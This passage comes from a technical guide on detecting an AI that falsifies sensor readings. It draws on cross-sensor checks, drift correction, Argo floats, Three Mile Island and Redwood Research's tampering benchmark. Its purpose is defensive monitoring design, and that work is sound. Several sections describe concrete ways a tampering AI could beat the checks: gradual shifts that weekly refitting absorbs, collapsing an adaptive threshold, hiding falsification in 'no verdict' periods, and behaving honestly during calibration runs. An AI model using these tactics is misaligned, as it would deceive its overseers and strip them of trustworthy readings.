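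Positive controls don't detect tampering that began before the first reading unless the overseers know the true value independently. If they take the false formula 38 + 4*m* and make the meter read another litre per minute too low, the residual is about 4 watts and the alarm usually goes off, just as it would with the correct formula. This shows that the tolerance is tight enough to catch a change, but it is no evidence that the original calibration readings were accurate. To test those, the overseers can set the real outflow to 6 litres per minute, confirm it by weighing the water, and enter 6 in the formula in place of the meter reading. The formula predicts 62 watts but the pump draws 54, and the 8-watt difference shows that the baseline is false.

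## Updating the relationship as sensors drift

A baseline that is accurate at calibration goes out of date. Bearings wear, deposits build up in pipes and electronics age, so a pump that drew 30 watts plus 4 watts for each litre per minute in January may draw 32 plus 4 in June. Drift is a gradual change in a sensor or process that shifts the relationship without tampering. With a tolerance of 3 watts and noise of 1 watt, the extra 2 watts would raise false alarms from 4 a day to nearly 230. The overseers therefore have to update the formula from time to time. But a falsified meter can shift the residuals exactly as a worn pump does, so updating the formula to correct for drift would also erase the evidence of any tampering.

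### One residual, several possible causes

Suppose the average residual in the pump check has risen to 2 watts. The monitored outflow meter may have started to read 0.5 litres per minute too low, or the holdout electricity meter 2 watts too high. Or both meters are accurate and a worn pump really does draw 2 watts more. Write *e*ₘ for the error of the outflow meter, *e*ₕ for the error of the electricity meter and *e*ₚ for the change in the pump's power. The average residual is

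*r* = *e*ₕ + *e*ₚ − 4*e*ₘ.

One equation can't determine three unknowns, and more readings from the same two meters only make *r* more precise. The changes can also cancel. If the outflow meter reads 0.5 litres per minute too high while the pump draws 2 watts more, the residual is zero and the overseers don't detect either change.

A second flow meter on the outlet provides another equation. If the two flow meters still agree, the change is probably in the electricity meter or the pump. If the monitored flow meter reads 0.5 litres per minute below the other and the power reading agrees with the second meter, the monitored one has probably drifted. This reasoning assumes that the flow meters don't drift together and that the AI can reach only one of them. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that related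 sensors often share a location, a supplier and the same protection, so an attacker can falsify all of them.

Comparing a sensor with a fixed standard measures its error directly. *Argo Data 1999–2019* (Wong et al., 2020) describes how Sea-Bird Scientific, an ocean instrument maker, bases its temperature calibrations on the triple point of water, near 0 °C, and the melting point of gallium, 29.76 °C. These temperatures are properties of the substances, so they don't change as instruments age. Researchers recalibrated three ocean floats recovered after two or more years at sea and found that their temperature sensors had drifted by only 0.001 to 0.0016 °C.

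Sometimes the data include readings whose true value is known, which can be used to correct for drift. Ocean floats measure pressure relative to the atmosphere, so they should read close to zero at the surface. If a float reads 3 decibars there (roughly the pressure of 3 metres of water), the operators subtract 3 from the whole dive. This corrects an error that is the same at every depth, but not one that grows with depth. Some floats' electronics also replaced negative surface readings with zero before sending them. According to *Argo Data 1999–2019*, this makes downward drift impossible to identify in about 5% of all profiles, the sets of readings that floats take on their way up.

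The tank has a similar constant, because the outflow meter should read zero when the pump is off and the valve is closed. Checking the meter under those conditions would reveal ordinary drift in its zero point. A correct zero reading is weak evidence against tampering, since an AI could report zero correctly and falsify only the readings taken while water flows.

### Salinity sensors on Argo floats

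Argo is an international programme that measures the oceans with free-drifting floats. A typical float descends to about 2,000 metres every ten days, measures temperature, salinity and pressure as it rises, and sends the results by satellite. *Argo salinity* (Wong, Gilson and Cabanes, 2023) reports that the floats had collected more than two million profiles in twenty years. Crews rarely recover a float, so nearly all correction for sensor drift must rely on comparisons with other data.

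A float calculates salinity from how well seawater conducts electricity through a small cell, and the calculation is accurate only while the cell keeps its shape and stays clean. The manufacturer states an initial accuracy of 0.0035 practical salinity units (psu), where one unit is roughly a gram of salt per kilogram of water. Argo aims for 0.01 psu after correction.

#### Comparing a float with the deep ocean

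The correction relies on deep water whose salinity hardly changes. Analysts use nearby reference measurements to estimate what the salinity should be along the float's path. They compare this estimate with the float's readings at the ten temperatures where salinity varies least. Comparing at fixed temperatures works better than comparing at fixed depths, because layers of water move up and down and would create differences unrelated to the sensor.

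The analysts then fit a series of straight lines to the differences over time, which smooths out ocean eddies and other short-lived effects. Oceanographers examine the trend and decide whether the sensor or the ocean has changed. If they conclude that the sensor has changed, they adjust its readings to match the reference. This process needs a long record, so corrected data usually appear 12 to 18 months after the measurements.

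Other checks can catch problems earlier. A daily test flags floats whose readings differ from those of their neighbours in space and time. Every three months, analysts also use each float's temperature and salinity to calculate how high the sea surface should be, and compare the result with satellite measurements. The satellite comparison helps because a fault in a salinity cell can't affect a satellite, whereas neighbouring floats may carry cells from the same factory.

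One set of reference data comes from ships, whose instruments technicians recalibrate regularly, and the other comes from Argo floats that analysts have judged accurate. The floats fill large gaps between ship voyages, but if several drifted by too little for anyone to notice, their readings could enter the reference set and make later drifting floats look accurate.

#### The batch that drifted salty

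Starting around 2015, an unusually large number of Sea-Bird's instruments began to give salinity readings that were too high. *Argo Data 1999–2019* traces the problem mainly to serial numbers 6000 to 7100, many of which drifted within two or three years of deployment. At the time, errors above 0.01 psu may have affected about a quarter of the profiles that Argo released before expert correction. A notice to data users from Argo (2021) reports that in some batches more than half the instruments had drifted by the end of their second year.

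The search for a cause took years. In an early note to the programme, published by Argo (2018), Sea-Bird wrote that it had resolved a problem with the urethane encapsulating its cells by autumn 2014, but had to consider whether that problem contributed to the drift. It began matching the serial numbers of drifting instruments to its production records. After many tests, some on recovered floats, the company confirmed that the cause was a change in the encapsulant, according to *Argo and Sea level science* (2023). The material broke down and probably let water into the cell. Sea-Bird changed its manufacturing at the end of 2018. In 2021 it told users not to deploy a further group of instruments built in 2018. Euro-Argo's *A "do not deploy" directive from Sea-Bird* gives their serial numbers as 10482 to 11252 for the main model. Abrupt salty drift has been much rarer in instruments built since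 the change.

Wong and colleagues estimated from the corrections analysts had applied that about 10% of all profiles needed correcting for salty drift, with a peak of about 17% in 2017 and 2018. About 90% of all corrections, salty or fresh, were smaller than 0.03 psu. That is less than a thousandth of the ocean's salinity of about 35, yet it affected global results. In a comparison of five data products that used Argo measurements, four showed an apparent rise in average global ocean salinity after 2015, probably because they included uncorrected readings. The fifth had stricter quality control and showed no such rise. Estimates of sea-level change from different instruments also began to disagree more. Eos' *Are Rogue Argo Floats Skewing Ocean Salinity Data Products* reports that the inconsistency between salinity products tripled in 2015–2019.

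The NRC expected ageing thermometers to drift in random directions, but the salty ones shared a defect and drifted the same way. Shared drift can defeat any check that relies on a majority of sensors, so an overseer who adds a third sensor should buy it from a different maker, or at least a different production run.

#### Correcting away a real change

Adjusting a float to match older measurements can erase a real change in the ocean. Suppose the salinity of the deep water along a float's path falls by 0.002 psu a year, and the nearest ship data are ten years old. A perfect sensor would read 0.02 psu below the reference. An analyst who mistook this difference for drift would add 0.02 psu to the readings and remove ten years of real change. That correction would be no larger than most of those Argo applies.

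Cabanes, Thierry and Lagadec (2016), in *Improvement of bias detection in Argo float conductivity sensors*, modified the correction method because salinity over large areas can vary widely from year to year and decade to decade. Newer reference data also help, but they are scarce. Wong and colleagues found a ship measurement within three degrees and fifteen years for only about 20% of the corrected profiles.

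The average difference between matched measurements was close to zero, at 0.0003 psu, and 64% of the differences were within 0.01. This is reassuring, but the evidence is not fully independent because analysts had used the same ship database to make the corrections. The corrected data also had a slight tendency to be too fresh in some regions. Wong and colleagues suspect small, constant errors went unnoticed, since a mild offset is often harder to recognise than a strong drift.

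### Recalibration, refitting and adaptive thresholds

Overseers can update the relationship on a schedule or continuously, or they can keep the formula fixed and adjust only its threshold. These methods differ in how much they depend on readings that the AI could influence.

#### Scheduled recalibration

The simplest way to schedule recalibration is to divide the drift the overseers can accept by the fastest drift they expect. If they can accept 1 watt of drift and this type of electricity meter drifts by at most 0.1 watts a month, the overseers should recalibrate at least every ten months.

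Some sensors can drift faster than past experience suggests. Among 10,048 Argo floats, fewer than 10% needed any salinity correction in their first two years, but a two-year recalibration schedule based on that figure would have been far too long for the worst batches. It is safer to recalibrate a few sensors from each new batch early and shorten the schedule if they have drifted.

Technicians should measure a sensor's error before they adjust anything. If somebody resets the outflow meter without recording that it read 0.5 litres per minute too low, the overseers lose the chance to find out why. If technicians record the error when they recalibrate against an outside standard, tampering can show up as an error that needs explaining. This won't work if the AI stops falsifying the meter whenever it recognises a calibration run, just as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions when they detected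 a laboratory test.

#### Refitting on a sliding window

Between recalibrations, overseers can refit the formula to the most recent readings, such as those from the last ten weeks. Each week, they add the new readings and drop the oldest. This method works better for gradual changes than for sudden ones, such as a switch to a standby pump.

A short window follows drift closely but gives a noisy formula, and it can mistake the ordinary differences between days for drift. A one-session reference for an AI chip, for example, flagged almost a third of the honest work from other days. A longer window is more stable but lags behind. If a relationship moves by *d* units a week and the overseers average the last *W* weeks, the next week's residual is about

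*r* = *d* × (*W* + 1) / 2.

With a ten-week window, a drift of 0.2 units a week leaves a constant residual of 1.1 units. The tolerance has to allow for this lag as well as the noise.

#### Adaptive conformal thresholds

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) presents a way to keep a conformal method's error rate on target when the data change over time. The method predicts a range for each value, and an error occurs when the true value falls outside that range. In a sensor check, such an error corresponds to an alarm.

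Where the ordinary conformal rule compares each p-value with a fixed rate such as 1%, the adaptive rule uses a working level αₜ that changes after every test:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here α is the target rate, errₜ is 1 if test *t* raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. An alarm lowers the working level, which raises the threshold and makes the next alarm less likely. A test without an alarm raises the level slightly, which lowers the threshold. With a larger γ, the threshold adapts faster but is less stable.

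Gibbs and Candès prove that over *T* tests the average alarm rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × *T*),

whatever the data do. With a starting level and target of 1% and a step of 0.005, the difference is at most 0.2 percentage points after 100,000 tests, or about ten weeks at one test a minute.

They tested the method on the volatility of stock prices, with a target error rate of 10%. Even though they refitted the forecasting model to the last 1,250 trading days, a fixed level sometimes missed this target for long periods. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, it did so during the financial crisis of 2008, while the adaptive level kept the error rate near the target. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this kind of guarantee as weaker than the usual one, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data. However,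 it holds even when changes are large, sudden and unknown in advance.

This strength should worry an overseer looking for tampering. Suppose an AI begins to falsify the outflow by a large amount and never stops. Each of the first tests raises an alarm, which lowers the working level by 0.00495. Three alarms in a row take the level from 0.01 to below zero, and the rule then accepts every residual, however large. Each quiet test raises the level by only 0.00005, so no alarm is possible for the next 97 tests. (Gibbs and Candès used the same step with a target of 10%, where bringing the level below zero would take 23 alarms in a row.) After ten weeks, the share of tests that raised an alarm is still close to 1%, as it would have been with an honest AI.

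The number of alarms is therefore almost useless for detecting lasting tampering. The working level is more useful because it stays around zero while the tampering continues, so overseers who use this rule should record the level and investigate when it stays low. They could also count an alarm in the update only after somebody has found an innocent cause for it.

### Slow tampering that refitting absorbs

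An AI can avoid even those first alarms by falsifying readings gradually. Suppose the overseers accept a difference of up to 3 units between a monitored sensor and its holdout, and refit the baseline every week to the previous week's readings. The AI shifts the monitored reading by another unit each week. The readings in the table don't include noise.

| Week | Total shift | Difference from last week's baseline | Difference from the original baseline |
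|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 (alarm) |
| 26 | 26 | 1 | 26 (alarm) |
| 52 | 52 | 1 | 52 (alarm) |

The refitted check never raises an alarm, and after a year the reading is wrong by 52 units, more than seventeen times the tolerance. A check against the original baseline would have raised an alarm in the fourth week. A longer window only slows the error's growth. With ten weeks of readings, the residual is 5.5 times the weekly shift, so the AI can still move the reading by 0.54 units a week, or 28 units in a year, without raising an alarm.

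Leaving the relationship fixed isn't a good solution either. Kravchik and colleagues cite work in which drift between two datasets, recorded at different times on the same testbed, made a detector trained on the older one useless. Such detectors therefore often retrain on recent readings.

Researchers tested gradual falsification against an autoencoder that retrains periodically, using only readings that raised no alarm. The attacker controlled one sensor and knew how the detector worked. The researchers simulated seven attacks from the SWaT water plant, using two methods of falsification and varying the length of the sequences that the detector examined. The retrained detector came to accept the planned attack in 45 of the 56 combinations of attack, method and sequence length, so excluding readings that raised an alarm was not enough protection.

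Some settings made the detector harder to mislead. With a lower threshold, the attacker had to falsify more data, and some attacks failed. Longer sequences had a similar effect but slightly reduced overall detection, from an F1 of 0.846 to between 0.82 and 0.83. In a test on artificial signals, the researchers ran a short-sequence and a long-sequence detector together, and either could raise an alarm. Alone, one detector accepted a large falsification after 5 sets of falsified readings and the other after 8, but the pair did not accept it until the 62nd.

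*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper on the same kind of detector, reached the opposite conclusion after the detector resisted all ten relevant attacks from the SWaT record. The disagreement suggests that success depends heavily on the settings and how the attacker falsifies the data, so an overseer shouldn't assume either result applies to a new system. Kravchik and colleagues also modelled only a few sensors for each attack and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, which probably made the attack easier. On the artificial signals, they found that an attacker with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any falsification. They consider such long attacks usually impractical, partly because a human operator might notice them.

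### Limits on how far the baseline can move

Overseers can keep the original calibration and compare new readings against both it and a baseline they update as the sensors drift. Comparing against the updated baseline catches sudden changes without constant false alarms from drift, while comparing against the original shows how far the relationship has moved in total. Argo similarly stores the raw readings beside the corrected ones, so anyone can check the corrections later or redo them with better reference data.

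They should also cap the total correction. In the weekly example, suppose the baseline may move no more than 5 units from the original. It stops moving after the fifth week, and in the ninth week the difference exceeds the tolerance of 3. The AI can then hide at most 8 units, the cap plus the tolerance, instead of 52. Overseers who investigate as soon as the baseline reaches its cap would discover the tampering several weeks earlier.

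The cap has to allow for drift that occurs without tampering. If recalibrations have never found more than 2 units of drift in a year, a cap of 5 should last for more than two years. When the overseers recalibrate against an outside standard, they can reset the running total of drift to zero, because the new baseline doesn't depend on the readings they doubt. If they reset it after every refit, the cap would have no effect.

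Argo's analysts are similarly suspicious of large corrections. A salinity sensor that has drifted by more than 0.05 psu usually shows signs of permanent damage, so they normally mark its data as bad and leave them uncorrected. About 12% of all profiles are lost because they can't be corrected, though that figure includes other faults. An overseer who stops trusting a sensor at the cap would also have to replace it or do without it for a while.

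As a further safeguard, overseers can require a physical cause before accepting an update. A proposed cause is useful when it leads to a prediction they can check. If worn bearings explain the pump's extra 2 watts, replacing the bearings should eliminate the excess. If the residual stays the same, the explanation was wrong. In Argo's case, the faulty encapsulant explained why the drift correlated with serial numbers, and drift became rarer after the manufacturer changed its process.

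Enforcing this requirement strictly would block many legitimate updates. Wong and colleagues say that most of the physical causes of salty drift remain unknown, even though analysts routinely correct for it. To avoid many false alarms, overseers could provisionally accept an unexplained correction, but count it towards the cap and schedule an early recalibration. Even when overseers find a cause, it may explain only part of the drift. If new bearings remove only 1.5 of the pump's extra 2 watts, the overseers still have to explain the remaining 0.5 watts. The cause could be a small drift in either meter, or the AI lowering the outflow reading by 0.125 litres per minute (180 litres a day).

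## Recognising conditions the relationship does not cover

Recalibration and refitting can keep up with a relationship that changes gradually. But a relationship can also stop holding within minutes, without any tampering or instrument faults, when conditions move outside those the reference data covers. The formula still produces predictions in those conditions, so the overseers need a way to know when to ignore them.

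### How a correct relationship fails

Suppose the overseers fitted the pump formula, 30 watts plus 4 for each litre per minute, at flows between 5 and 9 litres per minute. The real outflow then rises to 12, and the pump draws 78 watts, as the formula predicts. If the flow meter can't show more than 10, the prediction is 70 watts, and the residual of 8 causes a false alarm. If instead the electricity meter can't show more than 70 watts, an AI that reports a flow of 10 instead of 12 leaves no residual.

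A prediction based on a physical law can fail when one of the law's assumptions does not hold. When the tank is full and spills through an unmetered overflow pipe, the flow meters may show a gain of 120 litres while the level stays the same. The mass balance then has a residual of −60 mm, six times the tolerance.

Learned models can fail sooner. The kernel regression, whose stored states cover flows from 5 to 9 litres per minute, predicts 66 watts at 12 litres per minute because the nearest stored state gets almost all the weight. An untampered reading then has a residual of 12 watts.

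A new operating mode can change the relationship between sensors even when every reading is within its usual range. Suppose a standby pump draws 46 watts plus 2 watts for each litre per minute of flow. At 5 litres per minute it draws 6 watts more than the main pump, which raises an alarm, but at 8 litres per minute the two pumps draw the same power, so there is no alarm. A type of work missing from the reference data has a similar effect, as idling did in Kimpson's test of an AI chip.

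### The pressurizer at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a relationship that had stopped holding. Pumps circulated water in a loop through the core of the plant's second reactor, under enough pressure to prevent boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, connected to the loop by a pipe, controlled the pressure. It usually held about 800 cubic feet of water with 700 cubic feet of steam above it.

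In normal operation this was the only steam in the loop, so a gain or loss of coolant changed the pressurizer's level. Anderson (1986), in *Analysis of TMI-2 Pressurizer Level Indications*, explains that operators normally used the level to judge the total amount of coolant. If changes in the water's density are ignored, the relationship is

*L* = (*W* − *V* + *S*) / *A*,

where *L* is the level, *W* is the volume of liquid in the whole system, *V* is the capacity of the system outside the pressurizer, *S* is the volume of steam out there, and *A* is the pressurizer's cross-section. As long as *S* is zero, *L* rises and falls with *W*. Once steam forms elsewhere, it pushes water into the pressurizer. The tank was 2.12 metres wide, so if the system lost 1,000 litres of water while 2,000 litres of steam formed in the rest of the loop, the level would rise by about 28 cm.

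#### What the operators concluded

According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped just after 4 a.m. The reactor's coolant heated up and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds but stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of coolant, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through the valve and a drain line.

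The water level in the pressurizer began to rise after 48 seconds while the pressure kept falling. At two minutes, emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had learned in training to avoid filling the system completely, which would make the pressure hard to control, and they took the rising level as a sign of too much water. Within a few minutes they shut down one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The coolant began to boil about five and a half minutes into the accident. Steam pushed the level higher still, so the operators drained coolant.

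Other instruments showed that something was wrong. The pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F, and one emergency procedure treated 200 °F as a sign of an open valve. But the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak, so the operators discounted the reading. An alarm at 4:11 signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. Shortly after 5 a.m., the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam as well as water. George Kunder, a technical superintendent who arrived at about 4:45, told investigators that he had never seen the level so high while the pressure was low, and that the two had "always performed consistently."

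Much of the core was above the water level for long periods. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. It concluded that running the emergency pumps at full flow would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open.

#### A gauge that was right

Some investigators later argued that the level gauge must have failed, since it showed a full pressurizer while much of the system contained steam. Anderson examined four ways this might have happened, including heat damage and water boiling out of the gauge's pipes, and found that none could have produced the recorded levels. He concluded that the gauge was correct to within about 4% of its range. Experiments on a scaled-down system and a computer model produced similar levels. Several of the pressurizer's heaters also tripped in a way that some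 took as evidence of an empty tank. Anderson argued that water was entering the tank during most of the trips, but did not identify their cause.

If he is right, testing the level gauge would not have helped. The pressurizer had three independent level transmitters, and all three could have agreed on the correct level while the operators still drew the wrong conclusion from it about the coolant. An overseer who verifies each sensor separately can miss the same kind of failure.

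Similar conditions had also occurred before, although they seemed new to the operators. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the level rose while the pressure fell. Operators there interfered with the emergency pumps too, but the reactor was at only 9% of full power and the leak lasted about 20 minutes, so no serious damage followed. An engineer at the manufacturer and an official at the regulator warned of the danger, yet neither organisation told other plants how to respond. Overseers with several similar installations should therefore pool their records of unusual conditions, since a mode that is new at one site may have occurred at another.

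### The water gauges at Fukushima Daiichi

In the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, a level gauge gave readings that were wrong in themselves. Such a gauge compares the pressure of the water in the reactor with that of a reference column, a pipe of water beside it that is supposed to stay full. If the two bodies of water have the same density, then

level = height of the reference column − measured difference,

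with the pressure difference expressed as a height of water. The calculation uses the height of a full column. If 2 metres of water evaporate from the column, the measured difference shrinks by 2 metres and the gauge reads 2 metres too high.

TEPCO, the plant's operator, describes a gauge whose reading rose to 1.3 metres above the top of the fuel at 00:30 on 12 March and stayed there until about 06:00. That is roughly what the gauge would show if its reference column had partly emptied and the real water level was below its lower connection to the reactor. By noon the reading had fallen to 1.7 metres below the top of the fuel, which is roughly what it would show if the pipe on the reactor side had also lost all its water. The gauge was therefore probably measuring the water left in its own pipes for hours. Narabayashi and Kura, in *Development of Water Level Gage Drift Recovery System*, also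 attribute the false levels to evaporation from the reference column.

Things other than heat can also upset such a gauge. In 1992 the NRC warned that gas released during a rapid fall in pressure could make it read too high by about 40% of full scale. At Fukushima, a reading that stayed steady for more than five hours could have looked reassuring. To know whether to believe it, an overseer would need evidence that the gauge's column was still full, such as the temperature and pressure around its pipe.

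### Testing whether conditions are familiar

Eight days after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told operators of similar reactors not to rely on the pressurizer level alone, in a bulletin titled *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979). Unless another set of pumps had taken over, operators also had to keep the emergency pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was at least 50 °F below its boiling point at the current pressure.

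This rule works as a range test. Coolant well below its boiling point should contain little steam, so *S* is close to zero and the level is again a fair guide to the amount of water. The test requires only temperature and pressure, and the operators at Three Mile Island had readings of both. According to the bulletin's chronology, the coolant stayed at about 550 °F and 1,015 pounds per square inch from 20 to 60 minutes into the accident. Water at that pressure boils at about that temperature, so the margin below boiling was roughly zero.

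When overseers establish a relationship, they should record the conditions in the reference data so that they can run a similar test later. The simplest record is the highest and lowest value of each condition, but this misses unusual combinations. Suppose that in the tank's log the water level and the pump speed have a correlation ρ of 0.95. If *a* and *b* are their distances from the average, in standard deviations, the squared distance from the centre of the reference data is

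*D*² = (*a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*) / (1 − ρ²).

When the level and speed are both 1.5 standard deviations above average, *D*² is 2.3, which is ordinary. When the level is 1.5 below average and the speed 1.5 above, *D*² is 90, although each value alone is within its usual range. *D*² is the chi-squared score applied to conditions instead of residuals, and the overseers can likewise take its limit from the reference data. For a kernel regression, they can use the total weight for the same purpose. It is about 1.3 at a flow of 6 litres per minute and about 0.00000002 at 12.

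A range test covers only the conditions that somebody thought to record. The NRC chose the boiling margin after an accident had shown why it mattered. Overseers are more likely to choose the right variables before anything goes wrong if they list the law's assumptions, as in the derivation of the tank's mass balance.

#### Variables the suspected system cannot set

The formula covers flows of 5 to 9 litres per minute, which correspond to a power draw of 50 to 66 watts. If the overseers use the monitored meter to decide whether the formula applies, the AI can escape the check by reporting 12 litres per minute. They should instead use the electricity meter, which the AI can't alter. If the pump draws 54 watts, the formula applies, and a reported flow of 12 litres per minute should raise an alarm.

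The test must not depend on whether the pair of readings resembles pairs in the reference data. A reported flow of 6 with a power of 62 watts is unlike anything in that data, but this is the mismatch the check is supposed to find. A range test on the pair would misclassify the tampering as an unfamiliar condition.

Even if the electricity meter is accurate, the AI runs the pump and can actually move the flow outside the range the overseers have calibrated. The overseers can address this by physically limiting the pump's speed, or by requiring the AI to get permission before leaving that range. Weather and other conditions outside the AI's control need no such limit.

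### A relationship for each mode

When a system has several modes, a single formula for all of them fits badly or needs a wide tolerance. The pressurizer's level, for example, followed several rules during the accident. The table summarises Anderson's account.

| Condition | What the level did |
|---|---|
| Relief valve open, liquid water available at the connecting pipe | Rose until the tank was full |
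| No liquid water available, water in the tank at its boiling point | Stayed the same, because conditions in the pipe limited drainage |
| Water in the tank below its boiling point | Rose as steam condensed and the water warmed and expanded |
| Backup valve closed, tank at its boiling point, system pressure falling | Fell |

An overseer using such a table has to know which row applies. At Three Mile Island, a control-room light went out when the relief valve received the signal to close, and the operators assumed the valve had closed. The light showed only the command, and the valve was still open. Overseers should therefore identify the mode from the state of the equipment, for instance by metering each pump's electricity separately. The AI's log of commands is even weaker evidence than the light, because the AI may have a reason to falsify it.

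Tampering is easier to hide when the overseers don't know the mode. At a reported flow of 6 litres per minute, the main pump should draw 51 to 57 watts and the standby pump 55 to 61. Overseers who can't tell which pump is running have to accept anything from 51 to 61 watts. The AI could then run the main pump at 7.5 litres per minute and report 6, and the pump's 60-watt draw would be accepted. If the overseers knew that the main pump was running, the 6-watt residual would raise an alarm.

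Separate relationships also need more reference data. A conformal test at a 1% false-alarm rate needs at least 99 reference scores for each mode, and collecting that many for a rare mode may take years unless the overseers stage it in a calibration run. Changes between modes need their own rule, such as pausing the test for two minutes after each switch. The overseers should limit how often these pauses can occur, or an AI could hide tampering by switching pumps repeatedly.

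### Wider bounds and "no verdict"

When no fitted relationship applies, a conservation law may still set a limit. Suppose the pump is running outside its calibrated range, the overseers distrust both flow meters, and the tank's level has fallen by 150 mm in half an hour, a loss of 300 litres. Water can't flow backwards through the inlet, so the outflow averaged at least 10 litres per minute, or about 9.4 after allowing for the gauge's error at three sigma. If the AI reports 8, the overseers have grounds for an alarm without using the pump formula. This bound would not catch a report of 10 when the real outflow is 13 and the inlet supplies the difference.

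The bound also depends on assumptions, including that the tank doesn't leak and that the level is within the gauge's range. If these fail too, the check should return "no verdict", meaning the readings support neither an alarm nor a pass. The operators at Three Mile Island had no such option in practice, and they kept using the level to judge the coolant long after it had stopped being evidence about it.

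An AI that knows when the check returns "no verdict" can tamper at those times. Suppose the check returns no verdict for 2% of honest operation, or about 29 minutes a day. By under-reporting the outflow by 5 litres per minute during only those minutes, the AI could hide 144 litres a day without triggering an alarm or increasing the number of missing verdicts. If it can also create unfamiliar conditions, by running the pump too fast or warming a thermometer, it can choose when the check returns no verdict and for how long.

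The overseers therefore have to decide beforehand what to do when the check returns "no verdict". NRC's rule is a good model, because it keeps the emergency pumps running until the temperatures show that stopping them is safe. For the tank, the overseers might close the outlet, or have somebody weigh the outflow, until conditions return to the calibrated range. They should also record how often the check returns "no verdict" and which conditions caused it, and set a daily limit on these results.

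If unfamiliar conditions are common, staff may tire of closing the outlet and relax this strict rule. The lasting solution is to do a calibration run under those conditions and add the results to the reference data. Adding readings from the periods without a verdict instead would be dangerous, because nobody has checked them for tampering.

### Redwood Research's benchmark

The cases that matter may lie outside the familiar range in which measurements can be trusted. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built their 2023 benchmark around this problem. It trains a language model to read a text and predict several yes-or-no measurements of an outcome. Its trusted cases are free of tampering, but its untrusted ones include "fake positives", in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur.

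The benchmark contains four datasets. The last column of the table gives the models' AUROC for predicting individual measurements on untrusted cases, which is a separate task from detecting tampering. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | What the detector has to decide | Trusted cases | AUROC for predicting measurements |
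|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program has run | Programs built from 29 simple action templates; untrusted ones also use 76 harder templates | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really reaches its profit target | Stories in simple language from a narrower set of prompts | 0.92 |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last of several conditions for editing it | Instructions without edits that closely imitate the one in question | 0.84 |
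| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct or only passes its tests | Programs of at most four lines | 0.77 |

In the stories, for example, the measurements are what the language model GPT-4 predicts an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank, and reading the transaction records. A fake positive might describe an AI that builds a copy of the website and forges the records.

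A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a real positive above a fake one. Roger and colleagues compared their methods with simple baselines and with a ceiling, a model trained on the true labels that an overseer would not have. An ordinary range test is a poor detector because real positives in the untrusted set are unfamiliar too. One method, "dirtiness probing", still relies on unfamiliarity, but it trains a small classifier on the model's internal state to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look even less familiar than real ones. It beat the simple baselines on the stories and the text properties.

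The method that did best on those two datasets looks for signs of failed tampering. Its classifier learns to separate trusted cases from untrusted cases in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement suggests that something interfered with some of them. The classifier is meant to also recognise tampering that falsified every measurement. It still scored well below the ceiling on both datasets, and the ceiling on the stories was almost perfect.

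On the diamond data, four methods beat the baselines, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to the ceiling (far from it in the results section, close to it in the summary table). On function correctness, no method improved on the baselines, and even the model with true labels did poorly.

A rule that works on familiar cases can be worse than guessing on unfamiliar ones. In the stories, some classifiers fitted only to trusted cases scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake positives above real ones.

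These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small by present standards, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. The datasets were also fixed, so no system was trying to evade the detectors. Roger and colleagues recommended testing against AI agents with an incentive to avoid detection, and published their data and code.

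## Telling genuine change in the world from tampering

A real change in the world can set off an alarm even when the instruments work, the conditions are familiar and the AI is honest. A check that compares each reading with its own past level raises an alarm at any large change, whereas a check on the relationship between sensors does so only if the change affects the sensors differently.

Suppose the tank's outflow has been 6 litres per minute for months, and the pump has drawn 54 watts. The table lists three things that could happen next.

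| What happens | Outflow meter | Electricity meter | Check against past levels | Check against 30 + 4*m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town needs more water, and the outflow rises to 8 | 8 | 62 | Alarm | No alarm |
| Silt in the water makes the pump draw 8 watts more | 6 | 62 | Alarm | Alarm |
| The outflow rises to 8, but the AI reports 6 | 6 | 62 | Alarm | Alarm |

In the first case, checking the relationship avoids a false alarm. The silt is also a genuine change, but it affects only the electricity meter, so it breaks the relationship and produces the same two readings as the tampering in the last row. Tampering that affects every sensor equally, like the screen that fools both cameras, preserves the relationship, so the check misses it. To separate genuine change from tampering, overseers need to know how each kind of event would affect the sensors.

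### Sensors that respond differently to manipulation

*Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) works out when it is possible to tell genuine change from tampering. Its example is the market for carbon credits, which pays landowners for storing carbon in soil. One cheap way to estimate the carbon is to measure the light the soil reflects, but moisture changes that light, and most estimates come out higher for drier soil. A landowner who dries a field before the measurement can therefore collect money for carbon that isn't there, even though the instruments are working correctly.

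Song and colleagues write each sensor's reading as

*Yᵢ* = θ + *αᵢs* + error,

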